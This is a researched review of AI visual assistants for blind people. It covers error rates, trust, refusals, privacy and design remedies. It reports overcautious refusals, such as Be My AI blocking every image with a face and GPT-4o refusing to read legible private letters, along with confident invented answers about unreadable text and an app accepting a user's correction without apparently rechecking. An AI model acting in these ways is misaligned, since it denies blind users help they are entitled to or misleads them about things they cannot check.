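One blind man told Chang and colleagues that the lively, realistic voice "tricks you into thinking it's a human being" and gives a false sense of security. He said he would rather have no information than misleading information. The woman with the spray bottles wanted plain yes-or-no answers. In 2023, someone interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues similarly worried that people would take false information from Be My AI more seriously because it sounded human.

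These are users' own impressions. None of these studies compared how often people believed the same wrong answers in a cheerful voice and in a neutral one, so the size of the effect is unknown. A neutral tone would still have removed one reason to keep following the poor directions.

### Do experienced users know when to rely on an assistant?

Participants in the Cornell diary study rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 on average, although it gave false answers to more than a fifth of the questions it could have answered. One defense of this trust is that experienced users know the tools make mistakes and rely on them mainly when mistakes don't matter.

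There is good evidence that blind users trust AI answers less for some tasks than for others. One person told Sakib and colleagues, "If it's medicine, I am not going to trust the AI 100%," but didn't care whether a can of soda was Coke or Pepsi. People interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues avoided using AI to look for stains or dropped objects because the answers were often wrong and hard to check. In *Say It My Way* (2026), participants trusted answers about location less than other answers, which is sensible because they are often wrong. For medication labels and medical reports, they preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools. A participant in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025) "never fully trusted the app" as a personal policy.

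Blind people often also check answers physically when they travel. The blind people who tried SceneScout judged its street descriptions partly by how well they matched places they knew. One told Jain and colleagues that they would have to touch a pedestrian signal before trusting a description of it.

People also use these assistants for high-stakes tasks. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found that participants asked follow-up questions to identify medicines, confirm doses and check food for allergens, even though the researchers had warned them about critical decisions. The diaries don't show how many of these answers people checked elsewhere, but most people in the food survey seldom or never asked a sighted person to check.

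It can also be hard for users to know in advance how much an error would matter. Confusing Coke with Pepsi may not matter, but an app can just as easily confuse regular soda with diet, which matters to someone with diabetes. If an app identifies a can of peaches as pears, nothing in the answer will prompt someone whose husband is allergic to peaches to check it.

Experience probably reduces harm, then, by making people careful about whole categories of task, but it doesn't help them identify which answers within a category are wrong. Beginners lack even that protection, and *Say It My Way* found that some novices trusted the system from the start, including one who had never used anything like it.

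Limiting reliance is also harder when AI acts for the user instead of describing things. Sakib and colleagues point out that a person can't check an agent's scheduling decision by taking three photos of it. An error in the second of ten steps can affect all the later ones, and the agent may already have sent the message or submitted the form by the time the user finds out.

### Would it help to hear how sure the assistant is?

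The people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether and how an app should report uncertainty. One said that an app that announced it was 80% sure of a document would save time, because they would know to find someone to read it. Another preferred words such as "uncertain" or "possible", attached to the exact part of the text that was in doubt. Others didn't want the extra information, and one of them said, "Either it's working or it's not working."

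One person objected that an app can't compare its reading with the original document, so any confidence percentage would come from the same system that might be wrong. The objection is fair, but such percentages can still be useful because developers can test an app on thousands of documents with known contents and see whether about 80% of the answers marked "80% sure" are correct. The result may not hold for kinds of blurred photos that the test didn't include.

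URCam used a simple rule for withholding uncertain labels. It returned "Don't know" whenever its confidence in the best label was below 40% or its confidence was spread too widely across the labels, but nearly a quarter of the labels it did give were still wrong. Raising the threshold would probably have removed some of these errors, but it would also have meant more "Don't know" replies for people who had already had to turn the object round and try again.

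Other designs try to make users more doubtful without giving a number. *Beyond Being Accurate* reports that blind people who used ImageExplorer, a tool for exploring a picture by touch in several layers of detail, became more sceptical of AI errors than people who read AI captions. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) aims for the same effect by showing where several models' descriptions differ. More scepticism isn't always better. In the grocery experiment, a participant who rejected every label would have caught all seven or so errors but also rejected about 23 correct labels.

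## When should an assistant answer, refuse or hand over to a person?

Blind people disagree about how often an assistant should decline to answer. One woman in the Cornell diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues complained that GPT-4o would not judge emotion, gender or eye colour. She wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats". A blind man who tested ChatGPT's live video for Chang and colleagues preferred no information to misleading information.

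### Best effort or no answer?

People who want an assistant's best guess often have no other source of information. Another diary participant asked GPT-4o about the order of the buttons above his plane seat. The answer was inaccurate, but it helped him start to understand the panel, and he said that this kind of access could be "really life-changing". A wrong guess about a reading light would do little harm, and he could test the answer by pressing a button.

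The man who preferred no information was thinking partly of getting around. If an assistant says nothing about the path ahead, a blind person carries on with the cane as usual. If it wrongly says the path is clear, they might be less careful, and they may have no time to check.

Both views make sense if we compare what a right answer gains with what a wrong one costs. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, B the benefit of a right answer compared with no answer, and C the cost of a wrong one. An answer is worth giving if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

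p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong answer about a tie does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant only needs to be right more than half the time. It needs to be right more than 99% of the time about an allergen if the harm from a wrong answer is 99 times the benefit of a right one. In the Cornell diaries, 26.1% of GPT-4o's answers contained something false. At that rate, an unchecked answer is worth having only if the harm from a false one is less than about 2.8 times the benefit of a right one.

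A caveat helps if it leads the user to a check they can carry out, because a wrong answer then does little harm beyond the effort of checking. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues give two sample caveats. The first is to judge whether fruit is ripe by its softness and smell, which a blind person can do. The second, given with the identification of a chocolate cake, is to check the label for nuts, which the user may need the assistant to do.

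The assistant usually has no information about how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong answer to "What's in this can?", for example, is more serious for someone with an allergy. Some diary participants wanted the assistant to begin by asking about their goal, and the researchers suggest letting users choose how it behaves for different kinds of task. A user could then allow guesses about clothes but not about medicines.

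### "I can't see it" and "I can't tell you"

An assistant may decline to answer because the photo doesn't show enough, or because its maker doesn't want it to answer. The user needs to know which, because a better photo can help only in the first case. If the assistant just says that it can't help, a blind person may keep adjusting the light and retaking a photo that was already clear.

When an assistant lacks the evidence to answer, a useful reply explains how to get it. One suggestion from the diary study was that an assistant could tell the user that a receipt is upside down and ask them to turn it while keeping the phone still.

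GPT-4o seldom used refusals this way for text, since it tended to withhold private text and guess at unreadable text. It could therefore withhold a legible address from a participant but invent an answer about a blurred one. In sciencenews.dk's *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, Anders Søgaard describes a similar pattern, in which "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers", even when there isn't enough evidence.

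Another 15 of GPT-4o's 59 refusals in the diaries came when participants asked it to identify people or objects. When the question is about a person, both policy and inability can be reasons to refuse. Eye colour may be visible in a close-up, so an assistant that says it "cannot determine" the colour may in fact be following a policy. Gender and age are harder to determine, and Xie and colleagues found that Be My AI sometimes got them wrong. An assistant could describe hair, clothes and expression instead of guessing.

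### One letter read, another refused

About one in six diary entries (91 of 551) contained sensitive material, such as medical or financial information, personal details or faces. GPT-4o handled it inconsistently. It read one man a whole letter with details of his salary payments, but refused to extract similar information from another man's mail. It refused several requests about gender or eye colour from the woman who wanted best-effort estimates, while two other participants learned about their own appearance without difficulty.

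The photos and the wording of the questions differed, so these were not controlled comparisons. But Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues had added no privacy rules to their app, so different settings for each participant can't explain why GPT-4o refused some requests and answered others. The content of the request, its phrasing and the composition of the picture all seem to have influenced whether it refused. One man accidentally avoided a refusal by misspelling a request about someone's appearance as "Discord a man there".

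Another man told Chang and colleagues that an earlier photo system described people only if he mentioned his visual impairment. Anyone can type that they are blind, so such a rule does little to stop people with bad intentions and mainly excludes blind people who don't know they need to mention it.

Refusing to read a letter also doesn't keep it from the technology company, because the app has already sent the photo by the time the model refuses. The refusal only withholds the contents from the person who asked, who is often the addressee. They may then have to show their salary or diagnosis to a neighbour, which is less private than having software read it.

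The case for limits is stronger when a picture shows other people. Redmond, an early user of Be My AI, reported that it once gave someone's name without being asked and described another person's hair as messy. Someone in the background of a photo hasn't agreed to be identified. An assistant could refuse to name strangers and still say that a man on the left is smiling.

In 2023, however, the restrictions went much further. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) explained that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave out facial descriptions during testing because of privacy concerns. Redmond described a period when Be My AI blocked every image containing a face. The National Federation of the Blind, an American organisation of blind people, later complained that one version had refused any image with an identifiable human characteristic, even if it belonged to the person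 taking the picture. Its *2024 Resolutions* (2024) said this made the tool useless until the problem was fixed.

Removing the block didn't settle what a description should include. Bennett et al. (2021) note that screen reader users disagree about how and when to describe people's appearance. Some published advice supports mentioning race, gender or disability when it matters and the person in the picture has willingly shared it. A model can't tell from the face alone whether the person has done so.

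Privacy law also affects these tools. Be My Eyes says some US states and other jurisdictions may require consent before an AI system processes facial images. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) require users to agree to the processing of their own faces and to promise that they have permission from anyone else whose picture they intentionally submit. A blind guest who wants to know who is smiling in a party photo would therefore need permission from everyone in it first.

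### Who keeps the picture?

In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, the share of users who preferred AI to a human reader for sensitive papers depended heavily on what happened to the images. Hanuschock and Silverman also found that sharing the images put off disabled users more than others:

| What happens to the images | Users who would prefer AI |
|---|---|
| The tool neither saves nor shares them | 60%, with or without disabilities |
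| The tool shares them with a technology company | 17% of disabled users, 28% of users without disabilities |

More than a third of the disabled users in this analysis were sighted, so the 17% is not a figure for blind people alone. Also, the question was about preference, and someone who would rather have a person read a bank statement may still use AI when nobody is available.

The main conversational products don't meet the first condition. Be My Eyes sends Be My AI images to another company for processing and storage in the United States. It also records and stores photos, questions and video calls, according to its *Privacy Policy*, so calling a volunteer instead doesn't avoid storage. OpenAI keeps video clips from live conversations for 30 days, according to its *ChatGPT Voice* page. It doesn't train models on these clips unless the user chooses to share them.

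Organisations for blind people want limits on what companies do with the pictures, not on what blind people can learn from them. The National Federation of the Blind asked Congress and federal agencies to let AI describe scenes and documents "without undue restrictions", and to prevent the storage or misuse of images in ways that violate other people's rights. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that developers not censor descriptions without the user's consent and that they offer processing on the user's own device. On-device processing would come closest to the condition under which 60% preferred AI, but a model small enough to run on a phone may make more reading errors.

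Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also recommend warnings about sensitive content that don't block access to it. In their example, the assistant detects an address and asks the user to move the camera down unless they want it read. Moving the camera would keep the address out of later pictures, but the company would already have received it unless the phone itself detected it before sending anything.

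### What providers tell users not to do

A brief notice in ChatGPT's video mode warned users not to rely on the mode for live navigation or for decisions affecting health or safety. Screen readers missed the notice, so the people most likely to ask ChatGPT for the way to the stairs had no access to it.

OpenAI's current help page for ChatGPT Voice has a more general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and people should check important information. It doesn't mention blind users or walking. OpenAI plans to retire Advanced Voice, the mode that accepts live video, on December 11, 2026. Its replacement, Live, accepts photos but not video, so unless OpenAI adds video, blind users will lose the feature that Chang and colleagues tested.

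Be My Eyes made its warnings more explicit in new terms that took effect in February 2026 for new users and in March for existing ones. Users must agree not to rely on Be My AI for emergencies, prescription doses, food allergens or other critical health and safety purposes, or as a replacement for a cane or guide dog. Be My Eyes also tells people not to cross a street with help from either the AI or a volunteer. Bold passages in the terms are marked with asterisks so that screen reader users can find them. Google also warns against relying on Guided Vision for travel.

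These warnings match the evidence on where errors are dangerous, but they also rule out some of the tasks people most want help with. In the food survey, more than a third of respondents said they would rely mainly on AI to check allergens. Be My Eyes seems to expect some users to ignore its prohibitions, since it strongly urges those who do to have a person review the result before acting. Under its terms, users must also give up legal claims over harm caused by the AI's answers.

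Users also can't tell from a general warning which answers to doubt, because the same warning applies to a sharp label and a blurred one. A message such as "I can't read the first digit of the dose" would be more useful, because it comes when the person is deciding what to do and identifies the part to check.

### Getting a person to help

Telling a blind person to ask someone nearby, as ChatGPT did in the live-video study, leaves them to find that person themselves. A proper handover would connect them to someone who could help. Be My AI users can call a volunteer from the chat. Access AI, a feature of Aira's app, describes a photo immediately and then lets the user ask a human to verify the description. That check doesn't depend on the model that wrote the description, though there seems to be no published figure for how many errors it catches.

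Human help is easier to get than Aira's subscription prices suggest, but the free options have limits. This table combines details from Be My Eyes, Aira's *Explorer Tips* and Aira's *Consumer Pricing*, with subscription prices from early 2025:

| Service | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Be My Eyes volunteers | Free | Available at all hours, but untrained |
| Aira without a subscription | Free | Up to 5 minutes every 48 hours |
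| Aira's extra call for subscribers | Free | Up to 5 minutes every 12 hours |
| Aira's Build AI programme | Free | 10 minutes in every 30, for US users who agree to data collection |
| Aira's Standard plan | $99 a month | 120 minutes |
| Aira's Advanced plan | $199 a month | 300 minutes |

Aira interpreters are also free at partner locations, including Starbucks and Target. Aira later gave subscribers 10% more minutes and said it had no current plans to raise prices in 2026. Its cheapest subscriptions are for members of the National Federation of the Blind.

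If checking an answer took two minutes, the Standard plan would cover 60 checks a month at $1.65 each. That is two a day, about as often as the Cornell participants used their app. The free call every two days would cover only two of the roughly four answers they would have received in that time. Most people therefore have to choose which answers to check, or call volunteers for the rest. The Build AI programme offers much more free time, but a person who joins it to have a bank letter read gives up the privacy they may have wanted to protect.

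A volunteer isn't always the right person to help. Be My Eyes recommends human review of important AI answers, but under its terms none of its services, including volunteer calls, are intended for medical use. For a prescription, a pharmacist or a label that a device can read aloud would be a better choice. In a resolution, the National Federation of the Blind asked the Department of Veterans Affairs to provide such labels through a free mail-order programme. The programme couldn't support the labels, so its blind patients had to use retail pharmacies and share the cost.

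An assistant that tells a blind person to ask nearby staff for help may be sending them to someone who will also refuse. Another resolution from the same convention accused a growing number of Walmart stores of refusing to help blind customers shop.

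## What makes the answers more reliable?

When nobody is free to check an answer, errors have to be caught or prevented before the user hears it. The user can reword the question, software can help them take a better picture or add measurements that the picture lacks, and the assistant can check its answer or withhold it. Studies have tested remedies at each of these stages with groups of 15 or fewer blind people, but several measured speed or preference instead of counting false answers.

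### Wording the question

*Say It My Way* studied how much control users can gain through wording alone. Eleven blind people, four of them totally blind, visited a lab where researchers taught them five prompting techniques (ways of wording a message to steer a model's answer). They then used Be My AI (versions 6.0 to 6.3) in their daily lives for ten days, kept a diary, and discussed it in an interview. The lab visits and diaries produced 418 conversations.

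| Technique | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | Rates the answer | Types "helpful" or "not helpful" |
| Style prompting | Asks for a different length or style | Asks for less detail |
| Intention prompting | States the goal | Mentions a low-carb diet and asks if a soup is suitable |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Gives the reasoning behind a request | Explains that only the soup box matters, so the app can skip other items |
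| Image-as-text prompting | Describes what the object looks like | Asks for keys on a round green keychain |

Participants mostly kept asking plain questions, and some found the techniques unnatural. Eight liked stating a goal, and one noticed that Be My AI applied his goal to later photos in the same conversation, so he didn't have to repeat it. Ten liked the idea of describing an object's appearance, but they did this in under 7% of diary conversations, probably because blind people often don't know what an object looks like. One woman wasn't sure what her own keychain looked like. Binary feedback was the easiest technique but the vaguest. One woman typed "helpful" even though she hadn't found the exit door using the app's answers.

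People also came up with their own techniques. Nine split a task into smaller questions, such as which shelf from the top a box was on, and then where it was from left to right. One told the app that her next photo would show her hand touching a bottle, and asked whether to move left, right, up or down. This got around the reference-frame problem because she could feel where her hand was. Another explained that she was blind and couldn't see what was in the frame, and the app then described what was around the object instead of its place in the picture. Users can't count on this, though, because telling ChatGPT the same thing hadn't helped the people in Chang and colleagues' live-video study.

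Be My AI's replies were more than ten times as long as the users' messages. In a typical diary conversation, the user entered 10 words and heard 160; in the lab, the figures were 20 and 242. One reason is that the app didn't accept a question with the first photo. Users had to listen to a general description before they could ask for what they wanted, and six participants considered this a serious limitation. Asking for less detail shortened only the later replies.

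The study doesn't show that any prompting technique made answers more accurate, because nobody compared replies to the same photo and question with and without it. Participants reported success in at least 286 of the 363 diary conversations, but a few participants had accepted wrong readings of microwave panels or washing machine knobs. Participants used the most techniques in the 24 longest conversations, which had mixed results. That isn't evidence against the techniques, since people try hardest when a simple question has failed.

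Rewording can also introduce an error. When Be My AI gave the price of a dog bed as $699.90, a participant asked whether the price was $69.99, and the app agreed. He was right, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the app had analyzed the photo again or just accepted his correction.

Rewording the request didn't fix some problems. Be My AI avoided estimating sizes and distances, even when one man asked it to guess how deep the snow was. A woman who couldn't get a readable photo of a bottle asked how to improve it and tried many angles and distances without success. The app gave generic advice on taking pictures, such as making sure the room was well lit, when the usual problem was that the object was out of focus or partly outside the frame. However, when the needed information was missing or unreadable, sending another picture solved the problem in 66% of cases.

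### Pointing the camera

Better photos could prevent many errors. In Garg and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 identified far fewer products in flawed photos than in good ones. Perfect camera guidance might close most of that gap, although some products, such as round cans, are hard both to photograph well and to read.

*Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) reports a measured effect on aim. The researchers built a prototype to help blind people photograph things they want to sell online. It looks for the item ten times a second, uses sound to tell the user where the item is on a three-by-three grid, and lets them tap to take the picture once it is centred. They can then ask GPT-4o mini about the photo. Four blind or low-vision people compared the prototype with two other cameras:

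| Camera | Average distance of the item from the centre | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 46 pixels | 73 |
| Seeing AI | 123 pixels | 70 |
| iPad camera with VoiceOver | 127 pixels | 56 |

This is a large improvement, but the comparison included only four people and measured centring, not the accuracy of answers. Centring a tin in the picture doesn't ensure an accurate answer, because its label can still face away from the camera.

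A more useful guide would take the question into account. *Right this way* (2024) introduces a task that tests whether models can do this. Given a photo and a question, the model has to determine whether the photo already contains the answer, whether the user should move the camera left, right, up or down, or whether none of these movements would help. If a photo cuts off the right side of a cereal box, for example, it may be good enough to identify the brand but not to read the calories. If the calories are on the back, moving the camera sideways won't help. The task tests only the model's advice, so a good score wouldn't show how well a blind person could follow it.

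Camera guidance also has to continue when the user is busy. In *Exploring Object Status Recognition for Recipe Progress Tracking in Non-Visual Cooking* (2025), blind cooks wore a camera on their chest so that software could follow their progress through a recipe. In one video, the chopping board was entirely out of view while the cook prepared the ingredients, and the software's accuracy was only 40% despite good lighting. The researchers propose using several cameras or giving live prompts to adjust the camera, but they tested neither. Google's Guided Vision already gives spoken directions for aiming a phone, but there seems to be no published measurement of how many errors these directions prevent.

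### Adding evidence that the picture lacks

Even a well-aimed photo doesn't give the model a reliable distance or the direction the user is facing, but other sensors and maps can. In Sridhar and colleagues' study, the iPhone's laser scanner helped people find products on a shelf. StreetReaderAI's map data and exact headings probably contributed to its low error rate.

*Navigation and Interaction for Blind Users via a Cognitive Architecture* (Romero, Tomasic and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone assistant for indoor use that combines several kinds of evidence. Before anyone can use it in a building, someone has to mark fixed places such as doors and cabinets with "spatial anchors", which are points in a digital 3D map and need no physical markers. The phone compares its camera view with the map to work out its heading and position, typically to within centimetres. A route planner then finds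 the shortest path between anchors.

Anchors can also store information, such as whether a door opens with a push. They can't show whether someone is sitting in a chair, so the system uses object detection on live video for people and things that move. The language models that interpret the user's requests and answer questions are GPT-2, Mistral and LLaVA, which are all small and far behind current models.

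Eight people, six of them blind, carried out four tasks in a university building. The researchers switched the anchors and object detection on or off and recorded the average time in seconds:

| Task | Object detection only | Anchors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sofa and a bottle of still water | 240 | 246 | 149 |
| Find the desk nearest the stairs and the laptop on it | 132 | 187 | 106 |
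| Find the study table and a free chair | 135 | 71 | 73 |
| Go to the kitchen, find a cup and pour water into it | 290 | 276 | 166 |

Using both was clearly fastest in three of the four tasks, taking 20% to 40% less time than the better single method. Romero and colleagues attribute the exception, the free-chair task, to participants having learned the room's layout during other tasks. However, the averages are shaky. If each person did each task once, the eight results for each task were split among three versions of the system, so at least one average per task comes from two people or fewer.

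The researchers also counted what went wrong, on average, in each task:

| Problem | Errors per task |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition misheard the user | 2.4 |
| Object detection gave a wrong label | 1.8 |
| An anchor was in the wrong place | 0.7 |
| The user tried other commands instead of the instructed one | 1.8 |
| The user misunderstood the researcher's instructions | 1.0 |
| The user mixed up commands | 0.9 |

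The first three problems made people repeat a request, and the others made the researcher step in. Misheard speech was the most common problem, and a model with better vision would not fix it. The list has no category for false statements by the language models, so the study doesn't measure hallucinations. Half the participants complained about inaccurate distances, which the researchers had expected when the anchors were off.

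Romero and colleagues also credit conversation with making people faster, but their experiment can't show this because every version they tested included conversation. No one did the tasks without the assistant either, because the researchers thought that would be too frustrating. The results therefore support combining anchors with object detection, at least in a building that someone has already mapped.

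### Choosing when to speak

A correct instruction can still distract someone who is listening to traffic. *Time-Aware Assistive Navigation* (Kuribayashi, Shangguan and Ohn-Bar, 2026) examines how to teach a model when to stay silent. In an initial pilot, ten blind participants wore chest cameras while orientation and mobility instructors guided them over Zoom. The instructors gave short, frequent cues but mostly kept quiet at intersections so that participants could use their own training and hearing.

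The instructors also avoided numerical distances and preferred phrases like "keep walking straight". This seems to contradict *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, where blind and low-vision participants wanted distances in metres or steps. The findings may differ because those participants judged written descriptions, which have to include everything in advance, whereas a live guide can tell the person when to turn.

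Kuribayashi and colleagues used these lessons to create about 67,000 short videos of simulated street walks, with the right instruction for each moment. In 79% of them, the right instruction was none. A model that never spoke would therefore be right 79% of the time and completely useless, so the researchers used a score called F1 instead:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's instructions that came within a second of a suitable moment, and R is the share of suitable moments at which it gave an instruction. A model that stays silent has an R of zero, so it scores zero.

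GPT-4o scored 0.45 without special training. The researchers then trained an older open model, LLaVA-1.6, in three ways, and let each version guide a simulated pedestrian along 12 routes:

| Training of LLaVA-1.6 | Timing score (F1) | Simulated walks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.57 | 4% |
| Also the route plan, recent instructions and the reason for each instruction | 0.78 | 44% |
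| Also a separate yes-or-no decision on whether to speak | 0.79 | 50% |

Training the model only on examples of good instructions did little, since it scored about 0.57 both before and after. The model improved much more when it had to name a reason before each instruction, such as "obstacle in front" or "remain silent in junction", and was given the route and its own recent instructions. The best version still failed on half the walks and led to a collision about every 100 seconds. A real person with a cane would avoid some of these collisions, but no blind person has walked with the system. On real street videos, the system's timing score fell to 0.67.

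### Training the model and filtering its answers

People can also correct a model's guidance and use the corrections for training. In the second round of the pilot for *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, blind and low-vision participants consistently preferred guidance that people had edited, without knowing which versions were edited. They also liked a fixed format with a short overview followed by details. However, the researchers used their data to train software that scores guidance, not an assistant that gives it.

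*GuideDog* (2025) trained models to write the guidance. These models did much better on the benchmark than models without this training, including GPT-4o. But GPT-4o did part of the scoring by comparing each answer with a reference, and *VLAN* showed that an instruction can resemble a good answer and still be wrong. In *Seeing is Believing?*, a small model trained on damaged documents to discourage guessing hallucinated much less than GPT-4o, but this was also a benchmark result.

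A developer can also make an existing model check its answer before speaking. In *Sighted by Default*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a live-video assistant called VIA-Agent on a July 2025 version of the Chinese model Doubao. For each reply, the model restates the user's goal, examines the picture, and gives each claim one of three confidence levels. It states high-confidence claims directly. It includes uncertain claims only if they are important, and hedges them, as in "I think there might be an object to your right". It drops low-confidence claims and, if necessary, replies that it can't identify something. It also keeps replies short.

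Nine blind and low-vision people used VIA-Agent, Be My AI and the ordinary Doubao app, which also has live video, to reach destinations and pick up objects. Each person did nine tasks with each assistant:

| | VIA-Agent | Doubao | Be My AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct directions | 80.1% | 64.5% | 28.6% |
| Correct identification of objects | 94.2% | 88.7% | 30.8% |
| Replies with visual language the user couldn't act on | 31.3% | 89.8% | 81.8% |
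| Typical delay before a reply | 2.8 seconds | 2.3 seconds | 7.4 seconds |

The comparison of VIA-Agent with Doubao and Be My AI is some of the best evidence that an assistant's design can reduce errors for blind users. People reached their goal in 89% of tasks with VIA-Agent and 80% with Doubao. That difference could be due to chance, but people were also about a fifth faster with VIA-Agent. With Be My AI, they ran out of time in nearly all the walking tasks, which is unsurprising because it works from single photos and its maker tells people not to use it for navigation.

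The effect of the confidence levels is harder to judge. Zhao and colleagues found that VIA-Agent did worse when they removed any of its three principles: continuous guidance, short replies and honesty about uncertainty. But the accuracy figures don't show whether hedged claims were wrong more often than plain ones, and unless they were, "I think" doesn't help a user decide which claims to trust. VIA-Agent still got a fifth of its directions wrong. One reply in 20 also took more than 7.9 seconds, long enough for a person to walk over nine metres at normal speed.

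*Audo-Sight* uses a second model to remove advice that depends on sight. Participants favoured its guidance over GPT-5's in 62% of their responses. There were only eight participants, so this could easily be chance. They also judged replies about stored pictures without having to act on them.

### Showing several answers

Some blind people already compare apps to catch errors, and software can do this for them. Seo, Kamath and colleagues (2024) tried this with charts in *MAIDR Meets AI*. They built on *MAIDR* (2024), a program that lets blind people move through a chart's values with the arrow keys and explore them in other forms, including sound. They added a chat, maidrAI, that shows several AI answers to each question side by side.

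Eight blind and low-vision people used the tool to interpret box plots, which show the median and spread of a set of numbers. According to A11y Paradise's summary, participants looked for contradictions between the answers, reworded their questions, and compared the AI's answers with the sounds. The last check is the strongest because the sounds come from the chart's data rather than a model's reading of a picture. Participants who knew more about data were better at finding errors. Some participants found it tiring to follow several answers. The summary gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how many mistakes people caught.

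*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* does give numbers. The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe nine difficult pictures three times. Fifteen blind people, all with light perception at most, then had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable. They heard one description, a list of all nine, or a combined version that showed where the models agreed and disagreed. Each format came up 45 times:

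| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims correctly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Claims correctly flagged as speculation | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims of all kinds with the combined version as with one description. But nine descriptions contain more claims, and presumably more mistakes, than one, so this doesn't mean participants caught 4.9 times the share of errors. The share of flags that were wrong is more informative, and it was 21% with one description and 11% with the combined version, so participants became more accurate in their flagging as well as more suspicious.

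Disagreement between models is an imperfect sign of error. One woman doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. Models can also agree on something false, and trusting them then is a more dangerous mistake. One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about points on which all the models agreed.

Hedging also strongly affected people's trust in the single descriptions. People became suspicious of phrases like "appears to be", and one woman considered a description of a graph very reliable because it contained no such phrases, although it was among the least accurate in the study. If an assistant hedges only some of its doubtful claims, the others may sound more certain than if it had hedged none of them.

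The extra text takes time to hear. Thirteen of the 15 found the list of nine too much to process, and 11 preferred a short summary of agreements and disagreements. Many would use it for important questions, such as the path of a tornado, but it would be hard to fit into live guidance.

### Fewer false answers or fewer answers?

An assistant that withholds doubtful answers will also withhold some that are right. To show roughly how many, this table applies two hypothetical filters to GPT-4o's answers in the Cornell diaries. The moderate filter removes 50% of the false answers and 10% of the others, while the strict filter removes 80% of the false answers and 40% of the others.

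| Filter | Answers left | False answers left | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 468 | 122 | 26% |
| Moderate | 372 | 61 | 16% |
| Strict | 232 | 24 | 10% |

The strict filter withholds 37 more false answers than the moderate one, but also 103 more good ones. It is worthwhile only if the harm of a false answer is more than about 2.8 times the benefit of a good one. A filter that withheld a fifth of all answers at random would be worse than either, because the user would hear fewer answers and 26% of them would still be false.

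Real models show the same trade, as with GPT-6.1 Terra, whose answers about rooms were more reliable than Claude Opus 5.5's but fewer.

Hedging avoids some of the loss. In the example, the moderate filter withholds 96 answers, of which 61 are false. If the assistant gave them with a warning instead, the user would still get the other 35 and would know that an answer with a warning was more likely to be wrong than right. This helps only if the user can check the answer or do without it.

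A better photo or an extra sensor can let the assistant answer more questions and get more of them right, without trading one for the other. This is a good reason for the assistant to ask for another picture before refusing to answer.

### Nine proposed behaviours

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues combine many of these ideas in what they call the "visual assistant" skill. They based it on their diary study and earlier research, and divide it into nine behaviours:

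| Behaviour | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Neutral factual communication | Call a pizza "pepperoni", not "delicious-looking" |
| Adaptive communication | Ask early on whether the user prefers short or long descriptions |
| Goal-oriented collaboration | Ask what the user wants to do in the kitchen before describing it |
| Content quality guidance | Have the user turn a can slowly until a sound tells them to stop |
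| Comprehensive information | Give a best guess with a caveat instead of leaving something out |
| Contextual self-awareness | Start listening for spoken questions when the user's hands are busy eating |
| Privacy protection | Warn that an address is in view and explain how to keep it out of the picture |
| Transparent uncertainty | State how confident it is and suggest a check |
| Graceful hand-off | Admit that it has no manual for a device and suggest a specialist |

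They suggest three ways to put these behaviours into practice. Companies could train models on successful conversations between blind people and human assistants. App developers could describe the behaviours in the instructions they give a model. Users could adjust the behaviours in the settings, for example by choosing more privacy protection in some places than in others.

Nobody has tested the nine behaviours as a set. VIA-Agent comes closest, since it tracks the user's goal and expresses uncertainty, but it leaves out doubtful claims that the Cornell group would want an assistant to include with a caveat. Some of the behaviours could interfere with each other. One participant in the diary study preferred apps that needed less prompting. An assistant that asked about her goal, preferred answer length and privacy would make her answer three questions before it read the label on a can of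 soup.
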